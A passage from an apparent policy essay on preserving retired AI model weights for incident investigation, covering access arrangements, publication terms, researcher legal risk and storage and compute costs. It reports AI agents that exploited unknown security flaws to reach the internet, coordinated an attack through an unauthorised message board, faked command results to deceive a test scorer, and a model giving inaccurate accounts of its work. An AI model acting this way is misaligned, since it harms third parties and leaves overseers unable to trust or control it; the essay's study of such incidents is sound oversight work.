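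According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had locked down the weights of the whole family of research models by July 23. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model involved in the incident and of models derived from it. It then moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which it had missed. OpenAI needed several days to find every version in use even during an emergency, so a developer may not have a complete list of the model versions it holds.

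OpenAI still has the research model's weights, but for a time nobody could use them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. Two of the three were there on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third on behalf of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They could not query the model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI had good reason for caution, because the model had found and used previously unknown security flaws to reach the internet. While such a restriction is in place, investigators can learn no more from the stored model than from a deleted one, but OpenAI can lift the restriction. OpenAI says it will switch models back on only for particular tasks, in a restricted environment with monitoring and review.

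Without the model, Wijk and colleagues relied on about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board the agents had used to coordinate. These records were enough to reconstruct most of the attack and the agents' written reasoning. They were less useful for explaining why so many agents joined. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation's scope did not cover whether this training was the cause.

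A rerun could test part of that explanation. An investigator could load one agent's transcript up to the point where it first read the message board, simulate the outside systems, and run the model 50 times with the other agents' requests and 50 times without them. If the model joined the attack in 45 runs with the requests and in 5 without, the requests were leading it to join. If it joined equally often without them, its persistence in trying to pass the test would be the likelier cause. Running GPT-5.6 Sol instead would not show why the research model joined, because OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent.

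The transcripts would be good enough for this, despite some flaws. In about 7% of them, agents had deliberately faked the results of some of their own commands, mostly as small experiments, hoping to deceive the program that scored the test. Such a transcript is unreliable evidence of what the agent did to other computers. However, Wijk and colleagues found that the technique did not let agents see anything that was missing from the transcript, so the faked passages still show what the model read, which is what a rerun has to reproduce. Gaps are a bigger problem. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so an investigator would have to start the rerun from a point before the first gap.

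METR had asked for better access soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. A developer can meet that request only if it keeps unreleased models too. OpenAI did so in this case, but it did not commit in its July update or its technical report to keeping the weights for any particular period, or to keeping unreleased models after future incidents.

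Models cancelled before release raise the same question. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. If a later OpenAI model misled users in the same way, researchers would want to compare the two. Under a promise worded like Anthropic's, OpenAI would have to keep GPT-6.1 Astra only if its staff had used it enough.

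### Developers that publish their weights

A developer's promise to keep a model's weights matters less once the weights are published, because anyone can store a copy, the copies survive if the company fails, and people can compare digests to check that their copies are identical. In March 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025 under a more restrictive licence.

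However, the published weights may not be the ones the public used. The Grok-1 release was the base model, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, so an investigator could not use it to rerun a conversation with the Grok chatbot. Publication can also come too late. Until xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, outsiders investigating an incident with that model depended on the company, just as they would with a model from OpenAI.

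Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, so companies such as Groq could host them. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini, its main commercial line. Google's retirement schedules for Gemini give the dates when customers lose access, but those dates don't show whether the company keeps the weights.

If the medication app had run on an unmodified Llama model, the investigator could have downloaded the same weights and started testing without anyone's permission. The app's hidden instructions and stored notes would still have been on the app company's computers.

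## Ways to give outside researchers access to frozen versions

When a developer keeps a closed model, someone has to decide who else may run it and on what terms. OpenAI faced that question in 2023, when it withdrew a model that many researchers were using.

### The Codex withdrawal of 2023

Codex was an OpenAI model that turned plain-language requests into computer code. On a Monday in 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting the model by that Thursday. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Kapoor and Narayanan found 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts. They thought this was probably an undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere and papers still in draft. However, some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex only in passing.

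How much a study was disrupted depended on how it had used the model. Alvarado and Hufton (2026), in *Don't black box your research*, cite a distinction from a tutorial by Dunn and colleagues. A model is "off the data path" if it only produces something researchers can keep, such as a script for analysing data, and "on the data path" if the data pass through the model itself. A team that had used Codex to write a script could check and save the script and no longer need Codex, but a team that had measured how often Codex made mistakes could not repeat the measurement without it. Rerunning an incident also requires the original model, because the investigator is measuring its behaviour.

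After complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could apply to keep using Codex. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the company would decide who got access and had not explained who counted as a researcher, how long applicants would wait or how many it would approve. Access would also last only "for a limited period of time", which OpenAI did not specify. The company suggested GPT-3.5 as a replacement, but it was worse than Codex at some tasks.

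The programme does not seem to have solved the problem for long. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) still uses Codex as the example of a closed model whose withdrawal made many studies impossible to reproduce. The programme would have been hard for an incident investigator to rely on from the start, because a complaint can take six months to arrive and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether access would last that long.

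### What has improved since

Kapoor and Narayanan were too pessimistic in 2023 when they expected reproducible research on OpenAI's newer models to be close to impossible. At the time, OpenAI maintained its dated snapshots for only three months, according to AI Snake Oil. But the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 was still in service three years later, and OpenAI set its shutdown for October 2026.

Other companies were improving more unevenly. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, reviewed six developers and found that most did not make their versions clear or stable enough for reproducible research. Google was one of the better ones. It offered fixed versions of Gemini and published an end date for each. The report also warned that a version number is not enough if the filters around the model keep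 changing. For example, the image generators DALL-E and Gemini had both added requests for diverse people to users' prompts.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now normally provide dated snapshots and publish retirement schedules, so investigators are better off than in 2023 while a model is in service. Once a model is retired, they usually still have no procedure for requesting access to it. Claude Opus 3 is an exception, because Anthropic lets programmers apply to use it.

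### Which access answers which question

An investigator doesn't always need the same degree of access. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts access into five classes. Bucknall and Trager used these classes to analyse 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers about the access they needed. The table applies the classes to the medication case.

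| Class | What the outsider can do | What it could show about the ninth reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send inputs and collect replies, perhaps with the probability of each token | How often the model encourages stopping, and whether the complaint about the doctor matters |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy of the model further | Whether the app company's own training examples would make the advice worse |
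| Inspecting | Read the numbers the model computes while it writes | Whether the model registered that the woman might stop a prescribed drug |
| Modifying | Change those numbers while the model writes | Whether that internal signal affected the advice |
| Meta | See training data, earlier checkpoints, related models or technical details | When in training the tendency appeared |

The investigator could get every count in the medication case so far by sampling alone, including the fall from 22 to 4 when the complaint was removed. Bucknall and Trager found that basic sampling was enough for many evaluations of models in 2023, though researchers expected to need more access in future.

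Investigators can measure a model's behavior much more precisely if they can see token probabilities. Suppose again that the token "stopping" has a 2% probability after the words "you could try". An investigator who can only collect replies, and who sees that token twice in 100 tries, knows only that its probability is somewhere between about 0.2% and 7%. One who can see the probabilities gets the figure from a single request. If removing the complaint halves the probability to 1%, an investigator who can only collect replies would need about 2,300 samples with the complaint and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while one who can see the probabilities would need two requests.

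One token is not the whole reply, however, and the chatbot could give the same advice in many other words. The investigator can go further by scoring the reply that the woman actually received. The probability that the model writes a particular sequence of *n* tokens is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*,

where each *p* is the probability of a token given everything before it. For a long reply *P* is tiny, but comparing it between two conversations is informative. If each token of a 100-token reply is on average 3% more probable with the complaint than without it, the whole reply is 1.03^100, or about 19, times as probable. The complaint would then have made this reply far more likely, although the investigator would still need sampling to find how often the model gives similar advice in other words. The calculation also doesn't work if the model reasoned privately before it answered, unless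 the developer supplies that reasoning.

Scoring could also help identify the right snapshot before the rerun. If the app company was not sure which of two snapshots it had used in May, the investigator could score all nine replies on both. The right snapshot would usually give the replies a higher probability, if the hidden instructions and settings were also right.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies offer a "research API" with token probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, and old versions that stay available after newer ones come out. Some newer APIs no longer let customers set the temperature, so a research API would have to let researchers set it to match what a service used at the time of an incident.

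Outside researchers could use fine-tuning to test whether a change in training caused an incident. OpenAI blamed the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update partly on a reward based on users' thumbs-up clicks. With the previous snapshot and OpenAI's data, researchers could train the model with only that reward added and see whether it started to flatter people. They could then repeat the training with the other changes.

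The Mythos 5 incident is a case where access to a model's internals might help. AISI's reruns indicated that an honest mistake about the maintainer was unlikely, but they could not show what was happening inside the model. A researcher with access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, could use clear examples to train a small program called a probe to detect when the model is treating somebody as real. The researcher could then run the probe on the text of the attack. If it showed that the model had treated the maintainer as real all along, the claims in the model's written reasoning would be even less believable.

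A probe only finds a correlation, so the investigator should then change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In the medication case, the investigator could run the conversation once with the complaint about the doctor and once with a harmless sentence in its place. Copying some of the activations from the second run into the first would show which parts of the model carry the complaint's influence. If copying one group brought the count down from 22 to about 4, that group would be a good place to look for the cause. In 2023, the researchers interviewed by Bucknall and Trager disagreed about how soon such methods would be reliable, so it would be sensible to use them alongside ordinary reruns.

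Outsiders have rarely had this kind of access to closed models. None of the sample's 25 interpretability papers, which try to explain how models work inside, relied only on an API. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used models from inside the researchers' own organisations, compared with 1 of 18 academic papers. That contrast is large, although the sample overrepresents companies because it started from the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them.

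Sometimes an accurate description of the model is the most useful thing a developer can provide. Bucknall and Trager mention an author who tried to explain a model's behaviour on the assumption that its developer had trained it with human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the author that this assumption was wrong, so the explanations no longer applied. Eight of the 12 researchers interviewed complained about a lack of this kind of information.

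### Bringing a model back on request

The simplest way to provide sampling is for the developer to restart the old snapshot on request and give the requester access through an API. Johnson and Obradovich proposed this in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history and facilitate research* (2024). According to *AI model history is being lost*, they suggested that users should pay for access and for monitoring of their use, and that developers should not face penalties for offering outdated models. This would spare the developer most of the cost and some of the legal risk, and the price would discourage people without a good reason to use the model.

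The essay argues that companies are unlikely to agree, because an old model can embarrass them and they would gain little from offering it. It also notes that a company could refuse a journalist preparing a critical story, and that people without money could not take part. These objections are particularly strong for incidents. The woman in the medication case should not have to pay to find out why a chatbot gave her dangerous advice, and the developer has an obvious reason to turn down her investigator.

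The protection from penalties would also need limits. It seems reasonable not to punish a developer when an old model gives bad advice during an approved rerun, since nobody will follow it. But if the protection also covered the original conversation, the developer would escape responsibility for the incident under investigation.

### Studying a model inside the company

A developer may be more willing to share sensitive material if the researchers work on its premises. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements of this kind with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their "embedded" staff will work inside OpenAI with access to material that it does not normally show outsiders.

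Agreements with outside researchers vary in length and scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. From early December, Transluce will have access to a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and many transcripts from past training and testing. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that allow METR to sample from relevant checkpoints and set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

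These powers are useful for investigating incidents, but OpenAI designed the pilots to assess its current work. Transluce's terms do not mention retired models. OpenAI says Apollo's access covers selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints, and METR's first assessment covers one training run. The pilots do not appear to include retired models, except perhaps where a selected checkpoint belongs to an older model.

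Transluce could still ask OpenAI for a frozen version. Its agreement lets it request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant that access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. If Transluce requested the withdrawn April 2025 version of GPT-4o, the public would at least learn whether OpenAI was willing to provide it.

Critics say the access is narrower than OpenAI had promised. In September, Sam Altman said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied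 that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Access to staff and their messages is important for investigating incidents because files don't always show what was unusual about a particular day. In the Claude Code case, two unrelated experiments had hidden a bug from Anthropic's own engineers. An engineer could have mentioned these experiments in a short conversation, but an outsider might never have learned about them from the code.

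Being inside the company also doesn't guarantee access to the model. During their visit to OpenAI, for example, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could not run the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. An agreement for incident investigations should therefore name the snapshot and let investigators run it on inputs they choose.

### Access to internals without the weights

Researchers can study a model's internals without receiving its weights. With hosted access, they send an experiment to the developer's computers, which run it on the model and send back only the agreed results. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the exact activations, or switch off part of a model without knowing the original values. For the medication case, the investigator could use the developer's computers to suppress one group of activations, generate the ninth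 reply 100 times and return every version.

Access to a frozen model's internal values would give outside researchers a stronger test of causes than ordinary sampling, but the developer would have to adapt its research tools to an old, unmaintained model. The developer would also have to limit what researchers can send and receive, because unrestricted access to those values could reveal the weights. If the limits were too tight, researchers might not be able to check a surprising result.

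Under an agreement with OpenAI, Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models on OpenAI's premises, to monitor training and find faults rather than to rerun past incidents. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. An incident investigation would instead need the developer to supply the model and somebody else to choose the questions.

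### Depositing a copy with a third party

All of these arrangements depend on the developer's continued cooperation. Johnson and Obradovich also suggested that a public body or another third party could host old models and spread the costs across many models. *AI model history is being lost* expresses doubt that enough people would use such a service to cover its costs.

That objection is weaker if the purpose is investigating incidents. An archive could store encrypted copies and start a model only when an investigation needed it, instead of keeping every model running for the public. Somebody would still have to pay for the storage and for the computers used in a rerun.

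The main advantage of depositing a copy with an outside archive is that researchers could still use it if the developer went bankrupt or refused to help. The developer would have to deposit the weights, the code that runs them and instructions for using that code before an incident. The agreement would also have to specify when the archive may open the copy. If the archive needs the developer's consent, the arrangement protects against bankruptcy but not against a refusal. It would be better to let a court, a regulator or an independent panel give permission.

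An archive could split the decryption key so that neither its staff nor the panel could open a model alone. Every extra copy would still be another target for thieves. Developers will probably resist handing over recent models for that reason, and because the weights contain trade secrets.

A less drastic option is for policymakers to create an independently mediated programme for researchers' access to models, as Harrington and Vermeulen recommend. An independent body could decide which researchers to admit, while the developer kept the weights and ran the model. This would address unfair refusals without creating another copy, but it would not help if the developer deleted the model or went out of business.

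### Comparing the routes

The table also includes public release, which the opensource4o coalition wants for GPT-4o. It assumes that in each case somebody has kept the weights.

| Route | What it permits | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| API on request | Repeated sampling, and perhaps token probabilities and fine-tuning | The developer | The developer refuses or ends the access, or runs the model behind new filters |
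| Secure on-site study | Sampling, internal records, checkpoints and interviews, depending on the agreement | The developer, within the agreement | The old model is outside the scope, time runs out, or the developer removes important findings |
| Hosted access to internals | Reading or changing activations without receiving the weights | The developer | The research tools don't work with the old model, or the limits prevent checks |
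| Third-party archive | Whatever the deposit agreement allows, possibly without the developer's help | The archive, a court, a regulator or a panel | Nobody deposits the model, the code no longer runs, or the agreement is too narrow |
| Public release | Any experiment on the weights that a researcher can afford to run | Nobody, after release | The release includes the wrong version, lacks the serving system, or allows misuse that nobody can stop |

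An API would be the best route for the medication case, because the investigator needs a few hundred replies from one snapshot and other people could repeat the test cheaply. Sending a team to the developer's offices would be worthwhile only if the counts from those replies could not explain the advice, or if the explanation depended on private records about routing and filters.

On-site study is more suitable for the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the model could find unknown security flaws and had already used them against outsiders. A single investigation would not justify making it available through an ordinary API. The GPT-4o update falls between these cases. Outsiders could measure its flattery through an API, but they would need OpenAI's training data and the intermediate versions to find out which training change had caused it.

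Public release gives researchers the most independence and avoids the uncertainty of a programme like the one for Codex. Kapoor and Narayanan recommended that researchers use open models, such as BLOOM, for this reason. That is good advice for new experiments, where researchers can choose the model, but an incident investigator needs the particular model involved in the incident.

### Who gets in and what they may publish

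Developers reasonably want to know who uses an old model, especially one that can do serious damage. But Harrington and Vermeulen found that controlling access also lets developers favour research that fits their priorities or threatens them less. In the US government's pilot programme for sharing AI resources, for example, Anthropic donated credits for its models but excluded research on model safety. OpenAI donated credits worth $1.25 million that covered safety research.

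Approval can also take too long. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed applications for free or discounted access about every four weeks, and OpenAI took four to six weeks. Somebody who applied on the day the sycophantic GPT-4o update came out would still have been waiting weeks after OpenAI withdrew it. A preserved copy makes the delay less harmful if the developer does not delete it while considering the application.

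A fair scheme would publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and let somebody outside the company hear appeals. It should also admit people outside universities. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a narrow definition of "researcher" could exclude people whose organisations also campaign, and someone harmed by a chatbot may approach these people first.

The right to choose individual researchers is harder to judge. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are sensible, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had excluded someone for one of those reasons or for being critical of the company.

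Researchers also need to be able to publish what they find, and a company with the power to approve their reports can block unfavourable results. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR rightly disclosed this at the top, but readers could not know whether the approval requirement had changed anything.

The November agreements are better in this respect. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, and it can report any refusal to confirm.

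Transluce will control its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. The ban on publishing those results would be a serious problem in some incident investigations. It would have prevented Transluce from publishing test results about the unreleased model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report, which provides some oversight, but the public and the company that was attacked would not see it.

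Some findings are worth delaying. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. If a rerun reveals a way to make current models produce dangerous instructions, publishing the method at once would be irresponsible. The case for delay is much weaker when the problem exists only in a retired model that nobody can use. In either case, a result such as "22 of 100 replies encouraged the user to stop" reveals no trade secret, so an agreement could guarantee the right to publish counts while letting the developer remove technical details.

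Money can affect independence too. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI apart from the use of computers, equipment and office space. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's refusal is to its credit, but the prospect of such a large sale would make it hard for outsiders to judge an assessor's independence. Investigators should disclose such offers along with any payments.

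### Legal protection for researchers

If an investigator reruns a dangerous conversation a hundred times, with slight changes to see what makes the reply worse, a company's automatic systems may flag this as an attempt to get around its safeguards. Harrington and Vermeulen cite a study in which Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. In one case, Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after researchers tested whether its image generator copied protected work.

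The legal risk is less clear. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and companies can also sue under it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with legitimate access to information do not violate the Act merely by using it for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore think that a researcher who gets prohibited replies through an authorised account has arguably only broken the company's terms of service, but they consider the law uncertain enough to discourage research. The US Department of Justice has said it will not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

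Some companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules, an arrangement called a safe harbour. In August 2024, only two of the six developers in the review, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an explicit safe harbour for good-faith security research. It was not clear whether any developer's promise covered safety research. Researchers who rerun the medication case might therefore not be protected, because bad medical advice is a safety problem and does not involve breaking into anything.

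An access agreement for an old model can remove much of this uncertainty by permitting the tests in writing and switching off automatic bans. For a public test of chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied special versions of their APIs that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. The organisers provided secure laptops and a procedure for reporting flaws.

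An incident investigator also has to protect the person in the transcript. Harrington and Vermeulen consider data protection law a smaller risk for most research on models, because much of that research involves no personal data. But in the medication case, every rerun sends the woman's medical history back to a company. The access agreement should forbid the developer from using her conversation for training or keeping it longer than the investigation requires.

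## What it costs to store and to run old models

A developer that keeps an old model may have to pay for three things. Storing the files costs a few hundred dollars a year for a very large model. Keeping them runnable takes engineers' time and probably costs thousands. Keeping the model online, so that customers can get an answer within seconds, means paying for chips that are idle for much of the day, which can cost hundreds of thousands. Companies that say old models are expensive to keep are usually referring to this last expense, but an investigator can manage without a model that is always online.

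### A copy in storage

Take a model with one trillion parameters. Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so this is an assumption. If each parameter takes two bytes, the weights fill 2 terabytes, or about 1,863 gibibytes, the slightly larger unit that cloud companies use for billing. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* gives a standard rate of $0.000027397 per gibibyte per hour, which comes to 24 cents a year. One copy therefore costs

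1,863 × $0.24 ≈ $447 a year.

Google Cloud's archive rate, for files that people seldom open, brings this down to about $27 a year. Keeping three copies in different places, to protect against a fire or a mistaken deletion, would cost about $1,340 a year at the standard rate and $80 at the archive rate.

Cloud companies charge extra for moving and checking files, but these fees are small too. *Amazon S3*, AWS's price list for its storage service, gives an example in which checking 2,000 gigabytes of files for damage costs $9.25. Copying the model from one US region to another, at 2 cents a gibibyte, would cost about $37. Sending it over the internet to an outside archive would cost about $160 at the rate AWS quotes for Ireland. These prices support Anthropic's description of its promise to preserve weights as a "small and low-cost first step".

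### Chips that wait for requests

Before a model can answer anything, its weights have to be in the memory of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200, a common accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to IntuitionLabs. The example model needs at least 15 H200s, but cloud companies often rent them in machines of eight, so the practical minimum is 16. That leaves about 256 gigabytes of memory for the conversations in progress.

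Chip rental prices vary a lot. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* lists the company's own price as $3.49 per chip per hour. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists $5.97 or more for an H200 and $12.355 for the newer, faster B200.

| Chip and seller | Price per chip-hour | 16 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H200, Hyperbolic | $3.49 | $489,000 |
| H200, AWS | $5.97 | $837,000 |
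| B200, AWS | $12.355 | $1,732,000 |

Keeping the model ready at the AWS price for the H200 costs almost 1,900 times as much as storing one copy at Google's standard rate. But the AWS prices are for short reservations, and a large developer would pay less under a long contract or on its own machines.

*Economics of Claude 3 Opus Inference*, by a researcher who goes by Antra, estimates that a model of about this size costs its developer $25,000 a month to run. The estimate assumes 32 H200s, worth about $1 million, and a large discount. The hardware figure looks low, since IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s, or $1.3 million to $1.7 million for four servers. Raising Antra's figure in proportion gives roughly $380,000 to $500,000 a year for 32 chips, or about half that for 16. The developer's real cost may therefore be closer to $200,000 a year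 than to $837,000.

These prices also change quickly. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported a rise from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour for a machine with eight H200s. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) describes a further increase of about 20% in July, which brought the machine to $47.76. But older chips have become cheaper. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median price of the oldest group fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while that of the newest rose from $2.12 to $5.45. An archive could save money by running old models on old chips, though a very large model might need many of them.

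### Why the cost grows with the number of models

Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. This is because a set of chips loaded with one model can't run another until the software replaces the weights, so every model needs at least one set of its own, however few people use it. Ten old models at the AWS price would cost $8.4 million a year, even if one set could have handled all their requests.

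One set of chips may not be enough, because researchers tend to want a model at the same time. Antra took 18 months of personal usage records and simulated a group of researchers who all worked in the same way, sharing a set of chips that could handle about 20 conversations at once. If they worked at unrelated times, about 250 researchers could share the set with a 95% chance of never exceeding the limit. Allowing for waking hours reduced this to 75, bursts of use reduced it to 50, and a slight tendency for researchers to become interested in the same things at the same time reduced it to 25. Even with 25, the simulated service failed for an hour a couple of times a week.

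To avoid such failures, a company has to keep spare chips for the busiest hours and leave them idle the rest of the time. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem because it is based on the assumption that researchers use a model as heavily as Antra does. Few do, and the post itself describes the assumption as unfounded.

Idle chips cost more when a company has other customers waiting. If a set of chips is busy 25% of the time with Opus 3 but would be busy 70% of the time with a newer model, Antra estimates the lost profit at $120,000 to $170,000, which the post later treats as a monthly figure. That is several times the cost of the chips. The estimate is consistent with Anthropic's stated reason for retiring models, which is to ensure capacity for new ones. But the company loses this profit only while it is short of chips.

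I find the linear-cost argument convincing for a service that has to answer immediately, but it doesn't show that every kind of access is unaffordable. Antra calculates that if chips could switch between models instantly and at no cost, Opus 3 would break even with its chips in use 7% of the time. Most of the expense comes from keeping chips ready, which isn't necessary for an investigator who can wait a few days.

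### Access without a permanent service

An incident investigation needs little computing. Antra estimates that Opus 3 running on 32 H200s can generate about 8,000 tokens a minute. If 16 H200s can generate half as many, a hundred versions of the ninth reply in the medication case, at 600 tokens each, would take 15 minutes. Looking for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies needs 3,000 runs, which would take seven and a half hours.

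The table compares several arrangements for the example model, using 16 H200s at the AWS price.

| Arrangement | Chip time per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage only | None | $447 |
| One 24-hour booking for one investigation | 24 hours | $2,300 |
| A 48-hour window every month | 576 hours | $55,000 |
| Always ready | 8,760 hours | $837,000 |

**Loading on request.** The developer leaves the weights in storage and loads them when it approves a rerun. Antra thinks loading a model like Opus 3 takes between tens of seconds and a few minutes on older serving software, which would frustrate a customer but not an investigator. Finding the chips could take longer. A very large model needs a large group of connected chips to be free at once, and a company running smaller models on scattered chips may have enough spare chips in total but no connected group that is large enough.

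**Research windows.** Booking ahead solves the problem of finding chips. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* describes such reservations for short jobs on a future date. According to ITPro, customers can book from one day to several weeks, up to eight weeks ahead. The 48-hour window costs 16 × $5.97 × 48, or about $4,600 a month. A developer could also share one permanent set of chips among 15 models, giving each two days in a 30-day month, for about $56,000 a year per model. The total would still grow with the number of models, but much more slowly.

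The drawback is that an investigator who finds on the last day of a window that the hidden instructions were wrong would have to wait four weeks to try again, unless the developer allowed extra bookings for urgent cases.

Researchers could instead submit their inputs to a queue, and the developer could run them in batches whenever chips were free. This suits reruns because the investigator usually knows the inputs beforehand. Antra expects that a separate research system with queues, scheduled availability, slower answers and support for newer chips would cut costs by 60% to 80%. Cutting the always-ready figure by that much would leave between $167,000 and $335,000 a year. Using newer chips to save money could make reruns less exact, because different hardware can slightly change the model's calculations.

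Antra considers large automated experiments much harder to accommodate than ordinary chats. The study in the main example took about 400 samples under each of roughly 20 conditions, which makes 8,000 requests, but Antra's calculation uses 80,000. The job would take 80 minutes with 8,000 requests and 13 hours with 80,000, so it would fit easily into a two-day window either way. Antra also quotes an estimate of $200,000 to $400,000 a month in lost profit from such experiments, but it comes from a speculative answer by Claude Sonnet 4 and deserves little weight.

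For people who mainly want to talk to a model, Antra suggests a slow public service with automatic sign-up, normal prices and a limit of about five requests a minute. A waiting list would admit perhaps 100 to 200 new researchers a week. At five requests a minute, an investigator could collect the hundred replies in 20 minutes without asking for special treatment. The developer would need less spare capacity, but would still have to pay for the first set of chips, which must be ready at all hours.

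OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown. That would suit a large business, which might pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to avoid rebuilding a product. Few investigators could afford that much, and a right to buy a single day of capacity would help them far more.

### Keeping the files runnable

The program that runs the weights depends on other software, including the operating system, the chip's drivers and mathematical libraries, which suppliers keep changing. A developer can keep its current serving program compatible with the old model, but engineers then have to test every change against a model that hardly anyone uses. Or the developer can freeze a copy of the old program and everything it depends on in a package called a container.

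A container is cheaper to maintain, but it still needs a chip that can run its instructions, and cloud companies eventually stop renting that chip. The developer then has to adapt the program to a newer chip or keep some old machines. At the prices IntuitionLabs cites, two eight-chip H200 servers cost $640,000 to $840,000, about as much as renting them from AWS for a year or less. If the developer needed them for only one 48-hour window each month, buying them would take at least 11 years to pay off, even before electricity and repairs.

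People also keep finding security flaws in software after it is frozen. Engineers can patch the flaws and risk changing how the model runs, or leave the software as it is and run the container on a machine with no internet connection. The second option is usually better for reruns because it preserves the original code, and the investigator can load the inputs by hand.

Knowledge of how to run old models also disappears. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers mistakenly removed a workaround that was only eight months old. After five years, the people who knew why a strange setting existed may have left. Antra expected that once Anthropic had announced the end of Opus 3's ordinary API access, improvements to Anthropic's serving software would probably not reach the model. Each year without updates makes the old software less familiar to the people who maintain the new version.

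A yearly restart would reveal such problems while they are still small. An engineer could load the model, run a fixed set of prompts and compare the results with those saved before retirement. A one-day booking costs $2,300. If the work takes two weeks and an engineer costs the company $300,000 a year, the labour adds about $11,500. Storage brings the total to roughly $14,000 a year for each model. The labour figures are my assumptions, and a year in which the program had to move to a new kind of chip could cost several times as much. Even so, staff time is likely to be most of the cost of preserving a model for investigators. Storage prices don't include it, nor do they include the cost of guarding the weights.

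### Saving every update

Storage costs more if a developer keeps every version the public has used, including unannounced updates and versions withdrawn after a few days. OpenAI's shutdown list has 34 entries for models due to shut down between December 1, 2026, and April 1, 2027, and some entries cover more than one snapshot.

Suppose a developer has five large models and updates each of them every month. It produces 60 versions a year, and after ten years it has 600.

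| What the developer does with 600 versions | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Stores one copy of each at the archive rate | $16,000 |
| Stores one copy of each at the standard rate | $268,000 |
| Restarts and tests each one every year | $8.4 million |
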